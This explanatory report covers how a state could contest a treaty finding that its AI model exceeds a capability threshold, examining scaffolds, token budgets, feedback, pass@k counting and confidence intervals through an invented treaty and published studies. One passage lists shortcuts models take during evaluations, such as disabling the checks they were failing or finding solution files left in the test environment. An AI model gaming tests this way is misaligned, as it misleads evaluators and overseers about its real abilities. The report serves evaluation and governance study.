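# Contesting an AI capability verdict: test settings, sampling and what an accused state must be shown

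## What is a capability verdict against a state?

A capability verdict is a finding by an evaluator, the body that ran the tests, that an AI model is above or below a set level of ability. A rule or an agreement sets this level, called the capability threshold, and either forbids models above it or permits them only with safeguards. A verdict goes against a state when the agreement makes that state responsible for the model, even if a private company built it. The accused state then has to answer a claim about its own technology based on tests that other people designed and ran.

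No state has yet faced such a claim under a treaty. But government institutes already test foreign models and publish their findings, and AI developers apply thresholds to their own models. When a treaty case comes, the dispute will probably be over method. A model's result depends on the tools, instructions, computing budget and number of tries testers give it, so an accused state can accept that every recorded run took place and still deny that its model has the ability in question.

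### What a test consists of

The system being tested is a model, usually a large language model, which is a program that is trained on a great deal of text and produces text in reply to its input. A task is one problem with an outcome that somebody can check, such as answering a multiple-choice chemistry question or breaking into a deliberately vulnerable computer to read a secret string stored on it. In the simplest case, the score is the share of tasks that the model solved.

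A language model on its own only writes text. To attack a computer, it needs software, called a scaffold, that passes its commands to a machine, returns the machine's output, keeps a record of what has happened and gives the model another turn. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which average a little less than an English word. An attempt is one independent run of a model at one task, and the token budget caps how many tokens the model may use in an attempt. Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so the same model with the same scaffold and budget can fail a task on one attempt and solve it on another.

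Evaluators keep some tasks, called held-out tasks, secret. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a 600-question chemistry test with the American government's testing institute, says that models "overfit" to tests that circulate widely, so a trustworthy test needs questions that no model has ever seen. A model that saw a question in training may simply repeat the answer, and this contamination inflates its score. Secrecy also makes a verdict hard to contest. If an evaluator gives its tasks to the accused state, it can no longer be sure that the state's next model has not trained on them.

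### From a run to a verdict

Every score comes from a protocol, the full set of choices about tasks, scaffold, prompts, budgets, attempts, grading and counting. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines the term very similarly. The network joins testing bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The document is the network's first guide to good practice, and its completion coincided with a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

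In a single run, the evaluator connects the model to the scaffold, gives it a task with instructions, and lets it work until it submits an answer or uses up the token budget. A grader then records success or failure. The grader may be a program that looks for the right string or a second language model with a marking guide. The evaluator repeats this for every attempt at every task, applies a counting rule that turns several attempts at a task into one mark, and adds up the marks. The same model might have scored differently with another scaffold, budget or counting rule.

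Elicitation is the work an evaluator does after a first score to find the most a model can do, such as rewriting prompts, changing settings and adding tools. The network warns that too little elicitation leaves real abilities hidden, but that elicitation can also overfit. This happens when the evaluator tunes its settings to the quirks of particular tasks, so the score becomes a poor guide to performance on others. An evaluator can avoid this by adjusting settings on one group of tasks, the tuning set, and reporting results only from a separate group, the evaluation set. The network counts failure to do this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

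The evaluator then infers a capability from the score. For example, they might take "solved 60% of these tasks" to mean "can break into poorly defended company networks". This inference holds only if the tasks are a fair sample of the ability and the model solved them without shortcuts. The network's list of known shortcuts includes searching for the answers online, disabling the checks the model was failing, and finding solution files left in the test environment. Scores can also understate a capability, for example when a model refuses a task it could have done or the evaluator runs a degraded copy of the model, but an accused state has no reason to complain about those errors.

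Last, the evaluator compares the capability with the threshold. If the rule states the threshold as a score, the evaluator only has to check whether the measured score reaches it. If the rule states it in words, such as "gives a novice substantial help in building a weapon", somebody has to decide which score amounts to substantial help, and two competent evaluators could disagree.

A state can object at any of these points. If it blames the scaffold, it is disputing the score. If it alleges contamination, it may accept the score but deny that it reflects ability. If it reads the rule differently, it may accept both the score and that it reflects ability. The network's guide does not cover the interpretation of results, and a verdict is such an interpretation. The guide also excludes tests of agents, meaning models that use tools over many steps, although the network adds that much of its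 advice carries over to them. A cyber test under a treaty would probably be a test of an agent. The guide therefore gives the network's states shared advice on how to produce a score, but not on how to decide whether the score supports an accusation.

### Who judges models today

The American institute comes closest to the role of accuser. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate includes evaluating the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary" systems, with a focus on cyber,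 biological and chemical risks. It works with American developers by voluntary agreement. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) covers the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which provide for tests before and after release.

The institute has not needed an agreement with Chinese developers to evaluate their models. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, as NIST records, and later GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A treaty that covered closed models would have to give the evaluator some right of access first.

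The same mandate tells the institute to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help secure American dominance of international standards. A foreign government contesting one of its findings would quote that passage. It would not be evidence that any particular score is wrong, but it explains why such a government would want to see the method as well as the result. The institute may also have no permanent head and have stopped publishing its regular assessments, according to an unconfirmed account, Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. If so, the halt does not extend to guidance, since on 24 November NIST released for public comment *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do.

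Britain's counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has tested new models jointly with the Americans before release and, like them, has evaluated Chinese models. Neither institute's findings about a Chinese model establish a breach, because China has not accepted any threshold that the model could exceed.

The European Commission has legal powers that the two institutes lack. Under the European Union's AI Act, it can evaluate general-purpose models itself and act against the companies that provide them, so its findings, too, would be against a company, not a government. As the network notes, the code of practice that accompanies the Act requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result is not caused by a flaw in the test), external validity (it holds outside the test) and reproducibility. An accused state could reasonably ask for all three.

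Developers also judge their own models. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, the companies describe dangerous levels of ability, test their models against them and commit to safeguards. The developer usually chooses the protocol, runs much of the testing and decides what the results mean, so it can dispute a result privately before any finding is made.

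### Have states agreed on a threshold?

No agreement between states that was public at the end of November 2026 appears to set a capability threshold, and without a threshold a challenge procedure has nothing to apply to. The United States and China have come closest to the subject. In September Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He added that they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

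The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The one concrete result to emerge on AI was an agreement, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This limits how a state uses a model, whatever the model can do, so no test score could show a violation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, with no mention of limits or tests.

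BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) is the only account that reports anything broader, but it does not say what the guardrails are, and the other accounts do not repeat the phrase. At the same meeting, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The declaration that the United States and nine partners signed in mid-November deals with supply chains and critical infrastructure, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The promised exchange of testing practices is probably the most useful item here for a future treaty, because if it happens, each side will at least know how the other arrives at its test results.

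The most specific recent proposal for common thresholds came from a company, OpenAI. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could monitor and understand their models better. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* notes that he named no starting value. OpenAI's chief executive and president followed on 30 November with a proposal for industry-wide limits, described in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Neither proposal binds a government. Both rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Computing perplexity takes no scaffold and no repeated attempts, so a state would have much less to object to in the score. It would have more grounds to dispute the interpretation,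 since predicting text well is far from demonstrating an ability to break into a computer.

### An invented treaty

There is no real treaty to examine, so this example uses an invented one, small enough to check by hand. It forbids models that solve half or more of a secret set of 40 cyber tasks. An evaluator tests a model for which one party is responsible, giving it five attempts at each task and counting the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. This rule is called any-of-k scoring, or pass@k, here with k = 5. The model solves 27 of the 40 tasks under this rule, and the evaluator reports the figure and declares a breach.

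The treaty sets its threshold at 20 solved tasks, and the evaluator counted 27. But the rule does not specify whether a model that succeeds once and fails four times has solved a task, which tools the model may use, or how large its token budget may be. The evaluator had to decide all of this itself. To bring the result below the threshold, the accused state needs to show that at least eight of the 27 tasks should not count.

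An accused state cannot tell from a score of 27 out of 40 tasks whether it has grounds to contest the verdict. The model may have solved all 27 tasks on every attempt, or it may have solved a dozen of them only once in five attempts. The evaluator may have used an ordinary scaffold, or may have spent months tuning it on the same 40 tasks. The state's objection, if it has one, depends on which of these happened.

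This raises the questions of what the accused state must see to make a sound objection, or to recognise that it has none, and whether the evaluator can show it those things without revealing the tasks. Disclosure and secrecy conflict most over the transcripts, the full records of what the model read, wrote and did on each attempt. The transcripts would answer many of the state's doubts about the runs, but they also contain the text of the tasks.

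## How far do tools, prompts and computing budgets move the result?

The accused state in the invented treaty has to strike out eight of the 27 solved tasks, which would lower the score on a set of 40 by 20 percentage points. Changing how a model keeps track of its earlier work has moved a published score by more than that. Rewording the instructions or removing a single tool has usually had a much smaller effect, although these are probably the first complaints an outsider would think of. The size of the effect also depends on the kind of task and how recent the model is, so a state cannot simply reuse a figure from another test.

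### What each setting does

A scaffold affects the score through the tools it gives the model and how much of the model's earlier work it keeps available to it. The prompt, the text that sets the task, may include worked examples or tell the model to reason step by step. Many recent models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much reasoning they write before they act or answer.

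The token budget matters because an attempt that runs out of tokens scores zero, however close the model was to success. But a bigger budget helps only if the scaffold lets the model use it. A long attempt soon outgrows the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. Many scaffolds handle this by compaction, in which the model writes a summary that replaces the earlier part of the attempt. Without something like this, the model loses track of what it has already tried, or the attempt has to stop with most of the budget unused.

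The evaluator also decides how many answers a model may submit in one attempt and whether to tell it if each answer is right. A model with a single submission has to judge when it has finished, while one that gets feedback after each submission can keep trying until it finds the right answer.

Scores mostly rise as the evaluator gives the model more tools, prompting and computing power, so an accused state will usually argue that the evaluator gave the model too much.

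### The AI Security Institute's study

Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) have measured several of these settings together. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models with far larger budgets than testers normally allow: three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026. The models attempted tasks from five benchmarks:

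- FrontierMath, which consists of very hard mathematics problems
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines
- TerminalBench, where a model works through a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, which uses problems from real software projects
- HealthBench, which tests clinical reasoning

The team added data that AISI had already collected on two cyber benchmarks. One is a suite of 71 tasks in which the model has to find a hidden string. The other, The Last Ones, is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. These data cover a partly different set of models, which brings the total to twelve.

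All six models in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold, and each made five attempts at every task under each of two conditions. In one condition the model was told whether each submission was correct, and in the other it received only the message "Your answer has been saved". Token budgets per attempt ranged from 5 million on Humanity's Last Exam to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro, and up to 100 million in the cyber data. The scaffold compacted a model's context when it passed 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but a second language model stopped the attempt if three or more submissions in a row were effectively the same answer.

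McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of the extra budget by comparing each score at the full budget with the score the same runs would have had at a typical published budget. The gains below are averages over the six models, in percentage points (on HealthBench, in points on its own scale).

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Full budget (tokens) | Gain, all runs | Gain with feedback | Gain without feedback |
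|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.9 ± 10.1 | 11.4 ± 12.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 15.5 ± 12.3 | 8.3 ± 7.5 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 1.2 ± 0.5 | 1.3 ± 1.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.5 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.2 |

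On average, neither of the two large gains would overturn the invented verdict on its own. But their spreads are about as wide as the gains, so the average is a poor guide to what any one model gained. The FrontierMath figure is especially fragile because it rests on only twelve tasks. Each task is worth more than eight points, so the average gain is less than one and a half tasks. The tasks also came from the benchmark's public set, and newer models may have been trained on some of them.

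The tiny gain on SWE-Bench Pro also needs careful interpretation, because it is measured from 16 million tokens, the top of a typical range that begins at about 473,000. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later overview of the same work, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The two figures do not conflict, because they start from different budgets. But a state and an evaluator could each quote the one that suits them, so any claim about the effect of a larger budget should give its starting point.

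On TerminalBench and the suite of 71 cyber tasks, every model was still improving when it reached the budget limit. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. All six models in the main experiment have since been overtaken, so the effect of extra budget may well be larger for a model that a state has to defend today.

McFadyen and colleagues varied the budget and the number of submissions but applied compaction to every run, so nobody can tell from their results how much of a gain depended on compaction. They also tested only one scaffold, and they describe their results as a conservative lower bound on what extra computing can achieve.

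They also collected from 61 sources published accounts of how testers had set up these benchmarks. Of these, 69% gave no token budget and 46% did not say how many submissions a model could make. Someone who wants to contest a score from a source that leaves out these figures cannot tell whether the budget was large or small.

### Being told whether an answer is right

A model that is allowed to resubmit does better even when it learns nothing from the evaluator. McFadyen and colleagues compared the share of successful attempts after the first submission with the share after the last, averaging over both conditions. The share rose most on Humanity's Last Exam, by 17.3 percentage points, and least on FrontierMath, by 6.4. It rose by a little over 14 points on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, and by 10.4 on TerminalBench.

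Feedback on correctness made a clear difference on two of the five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16.0 with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three, the team found no significant effect on whether a model eventually succeeded. Of these gains, only the 25.2 points would overturn the invented verdict.

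Whether the feedback is fair depends on what the task stands for. Someone breaking into a computer finds out whether the attack worked, software either runs or fails, and a program can check a formal proof. In such cases an evaluator who reports success or failure only supplies information that would be available in the real situation anyway. But a person trying to answer a hard chemistry question has nobody to tell them that their first eleven answers were wrong and their twelfth is right. On such questions, feedback gives models an advantage they would not have in real use, and Humanity's Last Exam, where feedback helped most, is made up of them. The team anticipated part of this problem and removed the multiple-choice questions, because a model could have guessed its way through the options.

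An accused state could therefore make a strong objection if an evaluator gave correctness feedback on a test of expert knowledge, but only a weak one if the test was a computer break-in. How much feedback helps in cyber tests is unknown, since all the study's cyber data came from runs that had it.

Even without feedback, the scoring rule was generous: an attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, even if a later one was wrong. When the team counted only the first or only the last submission, scores without feedback fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

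Repeated submission can also exploit mistakes by the grader. A small language model marked the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, and when the team checked a sample of its marks against two stronger models, it had passed one wrong answer out of 2,186. The risk from such errors is tiny for a single answer but grows with each try. McFadyen and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, the error rate could add 0.5 points over ten independent tries and 4.9 over a hundred. The same arithmetic gives about 39 points over 999 tries. This did not happen in the study, where models made 90% of their gain on this benchmark within 13 submissions. A state facing a test with hundreds of submissions and a language model as grader would still have good reason to ask for the grader's error rate.

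### Cyber tasks and very large budgets

Cyber tests are the most likely subject of a treaty verdict, and the token budget has received the most attention there. In March 2026 AISI published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, a security company. Each tested models released by the end of November 2025 on some of its own private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. According to the study, recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

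If the treaty's 40 tasks behaved like AISI's, 8% would be about three tasks. A state that proved the evaluator should have stopped at 10 million tokens would lower the count from 27 to 24, still well above the threshold. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate, so the state would have to argue for a budget halved several times to remove eight tasks.

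The same post gives an illustration in which a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens "might reach 30%" at 50 million, which could carry it over a threshold. A state or an evaluator would be wrong to cite this as a measured result. For the results it did measure, AISI says the samples were large enough to establish that success rises with budget but too small to estimate the rates precisely. Its researchers also could not fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

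The larger budgets were not very expensive. The average AISI run at 50 million tokens cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, although the total rises quickly with many tasks and repeated attempts.

AISI's overview estimates models' time horizons on cyber tasks at different token budgets. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models, the estimated horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. If a treaty banned models that could reliably do eight hours of expert cyber work, the same model would comply when tested at the smaller budget and be in breach at the larger one.

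The horizon moves so much because long tasks consume more tokens. AISI found, across its own cyber tasks and a set of software tasks, that the tokens a model needs grow roughly in line with the time a person would take. A minute's work takes thousands of tokens, an hour's takes millions and a week's takes billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The relationship is loose, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields. But it suggests that disputes over budget will be sharpest for long, difficult tasks, which are also the tasks that a threshold for dangerous ability would most likely concern.

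### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The largest gap comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with one scaffold, which it calls a "harness", and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize ran both tests itself, so neither figure rests only on OpenAI's claim.

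The two harnesses differ in what the model keeps between moves. Under the Standard harness, the model writes notes and chooses which to carry forward. Under the Provider Adapter harness, the model's reasoning also carries over between requests, in a form outsiders cannot read, so the model can build on its earlier thinking instead of reconstructing it from notes. This harness also uses compaction to shorten long conversations.

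The two headline runs also used different levels of reasoning effort. The 62.7% run, under the Standard harness, used the maximum, and the 99.9% run, under the Provider Adapter, used "high". With both at "high", the scores were 54.8% and 99.9%, a gap of 45 points. More effort raised the Standard harness score considerably, from 38.6% at medium to 62.7% at the maximum, but made almost no difference under the Provider Adapter. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that Astra scored 96.7% there with reasoning effort set to none. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000, so a limit on spending would not have removed the gap.

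The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the benchmark compares the number of actions a model takes with the number a capable person needs, and squares the ratio. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for that level. A 37-point gap therefore does not mean 37% more games solved. Some of the gap may come from Astra repeating moves it had forgotten, rather than from games it could not finish. A pass-or-fail test might have produced a smaller difference.

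In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* had already reported that retaining reasoning and turning on compaction tripled the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives 38.3% with the two settings and 7.8% in the official test, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. That is almost a fivefold increase, so the two figures probably do not come from the same set of games. Constantin points out that a widely repeated comparison after Astra's launch was also mismatched, because it set Astra's Provider Adapter score of 99.9% against Sol's Standard score of 7.8%. Astra scored 62.7% under the Standard harness.

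François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded to the July result by accepting general settings that any customer can switch on but rejecting scaffolds built for the benchmark. In an experiment with Duke University that supports this distinction, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game with a scaffold built by hand for it and 0% on an unfamiliar game. A score like that 97.1% mostly measures the work of the people who built the scaffold. An accused state would have a much better case if it could show that an evaluator had built its scaffold around the test tasks than if it complained about retained reasoning.

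### The dispute over o3

The ARC-AGI-3 gap was easy to explain because one organisation ran both tests and published the settings. An earlier gap, on the FrontierMath benchmark, was harder to explain. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved more than 25% of the problems. When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the benchmark, tested it and measured about 10%.

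Epoch suggested several possible reasons why its score for o3 was lower than OpenAI's. OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold or more computing, and the two tests had covered different versions of the benchmark, one with 180 problems and one with 290. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 in December, said that OpenAI had released a different model, tuned for use in its products. OpenAI's December announcement had also included a lower score close to Epoch's, but the higher one got the attention.

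Each explanation is plausible, and more than one may be true. McFadyen and colleagues record that Epoch's published FrontierMath tests from that spring allowed 100,000 tokens per attempt, a hundredth of the budget in their own study, which makes the computing explanation easy to believe. But nobody published a test that changed one factor at a time, so outsiders cannot say how much each factor contributed to the 15 points. In a treaty dispute, the same lack of evidence would leave the accused state unable to tell whether to contest the scaffold, the budget or the choice of problems. The state would also have to ask whether the evaluator had tested the same version of the model that it was answerable for.

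### When several countries ran the same tests

In the autumn of 2024, the American, British and Singaporean national testing institutes ran the same public benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, to see whether their results would agree. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), published by Singapore's institute, SG AISI, reports that on a set of school-level mathematics problems the Americans measured 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporeans 89.9%, although all three had used the same style of prompt. The teams shared their code and output logs, reviewed the transcripts together, and traced the differences to the limit on answer length and to the software that extracted the final answer from the model's text. After the corrections, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

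A second test, on reading comprehension, produced a wider gap, though nobody had made a mistake. All three countries tested the same model on the same questions, but the Americans had asked it to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving their prompt for this benchmark. They scored 82.7, against 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain, on a scale that combines completeness and accuracy.

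These differences are all under 20 points, but they arose among friendly institutes whose experts met every week. The first gap closed because the questions were public and each team could easily read the others' transcripts. Sharing transcripts would not be easy with held-out questions.

A later exercise tested agents on cyber tasks, which is closer to what a treaty would need, and here small changes mattered less. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe how the British institute, the European Union's AI Office and Australia ran two open-source models, labelled E and F, on two public sets of cyber tasks, Cybench and Intercode. The baseline was ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The teams then changed one setting at a time:

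- **Prompt.** Extra instructions to reason step by step lowered the average score, by up to about six points on Intercode, but the statistical analysis found no significant effect.
- **Tools.** Taking away the tool for running Python, or the one for system commands, had no significant effect either, because the models found a way round it. Without the Python tool, for example, they started Python from the command line. Their token use rose sharply.
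- **Temperature.** This setting controls how random the model's choice of words is. Higher values hurt one model and left the other alone, perhaps because the second had other settings that already limited the randomness.
- **Token budget.** Doubling it to 5 million tokens made almost no difference.

The last result need not contradict AISI's work with Irregular, because the models differed. AISI says that many earlier models levelled off quickly and that the pattern began to change in November 2025. Model E ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, yet more tokens did not help it. A state or an evaluator that wants to blame the budget therefore needs to test a larger or smaller one, because a count of the attempts that hit the limit is weak evidence that the budget affected the result.

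The institutes' published accounts also differ on which model did worse at higher temperatures. Seah and colleagues name Model E, while AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, names Model F. Seah and colleagues' fuller account is probably correct, since it analyses the temperature results in detail. The error is harmless in a study of methods with anonymous models, but in a verdict it would attribute a finding to the wrong country's model.

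According to the summary, both models also ran into faults in the test machines on between 13% and 40% of the tasks they failed. A second evaluator that repaired these faults might report a higher score for the same model.

Some of the variation in the exercise was unrelated to settings. Model F had mixed results on 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, solving them on some attempts and failing them on others, and Model E had mixed results on 39.

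## How far do sampling and counting rules move the result?

Model F had mixed results on 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, succeeding in some of its ten attempts but not all. Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds would add all 45 to its score, while requiring all ten to succeed would add none of them. The two scores would differ by 57 percentage points, more than the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two headline scores on ARC-AGI-3.

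Few evaluators would insist on ten successes out of ten, so the rules likely to be proposed for a treaty would produce results that differ less than this. Those results can still fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

### The same model at 20% and at 67%

Suppose the model in the invented treaty, which solved 27 of the 40 tasks under any-of-5 scoring, has a 20% chance of success on every attempt at every task. It fails a task five times in a row with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%, so it has about a 67% chance of solving the task at least once. Over 40 tasks that comes to about 27. The accused state and the evaluator can both truthfully report their results, 20% of attempts and 67% of tasks, and the treaty's 50% limit lies between the two figures.

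A model that always solves eight of the tasks and never solves the other 32 also succeeds on 20% of attempts. Its score stays at 20% under any-of-5 scoring, so it complies easily. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks each of these models would solve on average. It also includes a model that always solves 27 tasks and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per task (any success counts) | 20% chance on every task | 8 always solved, 32 never | 27 always solved, 13 never |
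|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8 | 27 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 8 | 27 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 8 | 27 |
| 5 | 26.9 | 8 | 27 |
| 10 | 35.7 | 8 | 27 |

With three attempts per task, the model with a 20% chance of solving each task would breach the limit about half the time, and with five it would nearly always breach it. The model that always solves 27 tasks would breach it under any rule.

A state that knows only the 20% average cannot tell whether its model would score 8 or 27 under the evaluator's rule. Per-task results settle this, because anyone with the successes and attempts for each task can recount the same runs under a different rule.

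Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, set out the formula for the recount. If a task has c successes in N attempts, the estimated chance that k attempts include at least one success is

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain a success. For a task with one success in five attempts and k = 3, there are ten possible groups and four of them miss the success, so the task counts as 0.6 of a solved task. The evaluator has to do this for each task and then average. Milletarì and Kundu warn that applying the rule to the overall average instead generally gives a different number.

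The accused state may not need the formula. If its model solved at least 20 of the 27 tasks on all five attempts, no rule for counting attempts can bring the total below the limit, and the state should drop this objection. If the model solved most of the 27 only once or twice, the verdict depends on the rule. For example, if a model had a 20% chance of solving each task on any attempt, a rule requiring three successes in five would credit it with only about two tasks.

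### Counting rules and real models

Real models fall between these extremes. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran three open-weight models ten times on each of the 500 software repairs in the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark, with two scaffolds and two randomness settings, for a total of 60,000 attempts. With one of the scaffolds, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt and 52.9% under any-of-5 scoring. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, any-of-5 scoring would have given about 88%. The actual figure was much lower because the model's successes were concentrated on certain tasks, and it solved 15.5% of tasks on all five attempts. On a 40-task test, its two scores would be about 14 and 21 tasks, so the counting rule alone would take it over the invented limit.

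A comparison of an American and a Chinese model comes closer to an international dispute. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 simulated office jobs, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had almost the same average, and the difference was smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

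| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Tasks solved at least once in 20 attempts | 71.0% | 93.9% |
| Tasks never solved | 147 | 31 |
| Tasks solved on all 20 attempts | 231 | 68 |

If an agreement banned models that could solve 80% of these tasks at least once in 20 attempts, Kimi-K3 would be in breach and Astra would comply. The reverse would be true if it banned models that solved 40% of them every time. Two governments that knew these figures in advance would have good reason to argue for different rules. These tasks are office work, which is not a dangerous ability, and nobody knows whether the two models would differ in the same way on cyber tasks.

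Evaluators can publish this kind of count without describing any of the tasks. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of 25 banking tasks with eight attempts at each, reports how many tasks a model never, sometimes or always completed. In one setting, a Gemini model completed 19 tasks on some but not all attempts and none on all eight, while a Claude Opus model completed 11 on some but not all attempts and six on all eight. The Gemini model therefore scored higher when one success in eight attempts was enough, by 19 tasks to 17, but the Opus model scored higher when all eight had to succeed.

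An evaluator could defend any-of-5 scoring by citing *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), which treats any-of-k as a measure of capability and success on every attempt as a measure of reliability. The paper recommends any-of-k for work where a person can review several outputs and pick the best, a condition that fits some kinds of misuse better than others.

### How much 40 tasks can establish

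The 40 tasks are themselves a sample. Had the evaluator written a different 40 of the same kind, the model would probably have solved a different number. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks, the interval runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, meaning that intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95 times in 100. For 27 tasks out of 40, the interval is about 52% to 80%. For 24 out of 40, it is about 45% to 74%, so the evaluator could not exclude a true rate below the treaty's limit of 50%.

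The lowest count out of 40 whose 95% interval lies wholly above 50% is 27. With 26, the lower end is 49.5%. If the treaty required the evaluator to be 95% confident, the accused state would have to strike out only one task, compared with eight if only the count mattered. The invented treaty specifies neither standard, so the two sides would argue over which one applies after the result was known. A score of 24 would not have shown compliance either, since its interval reaches 74%.

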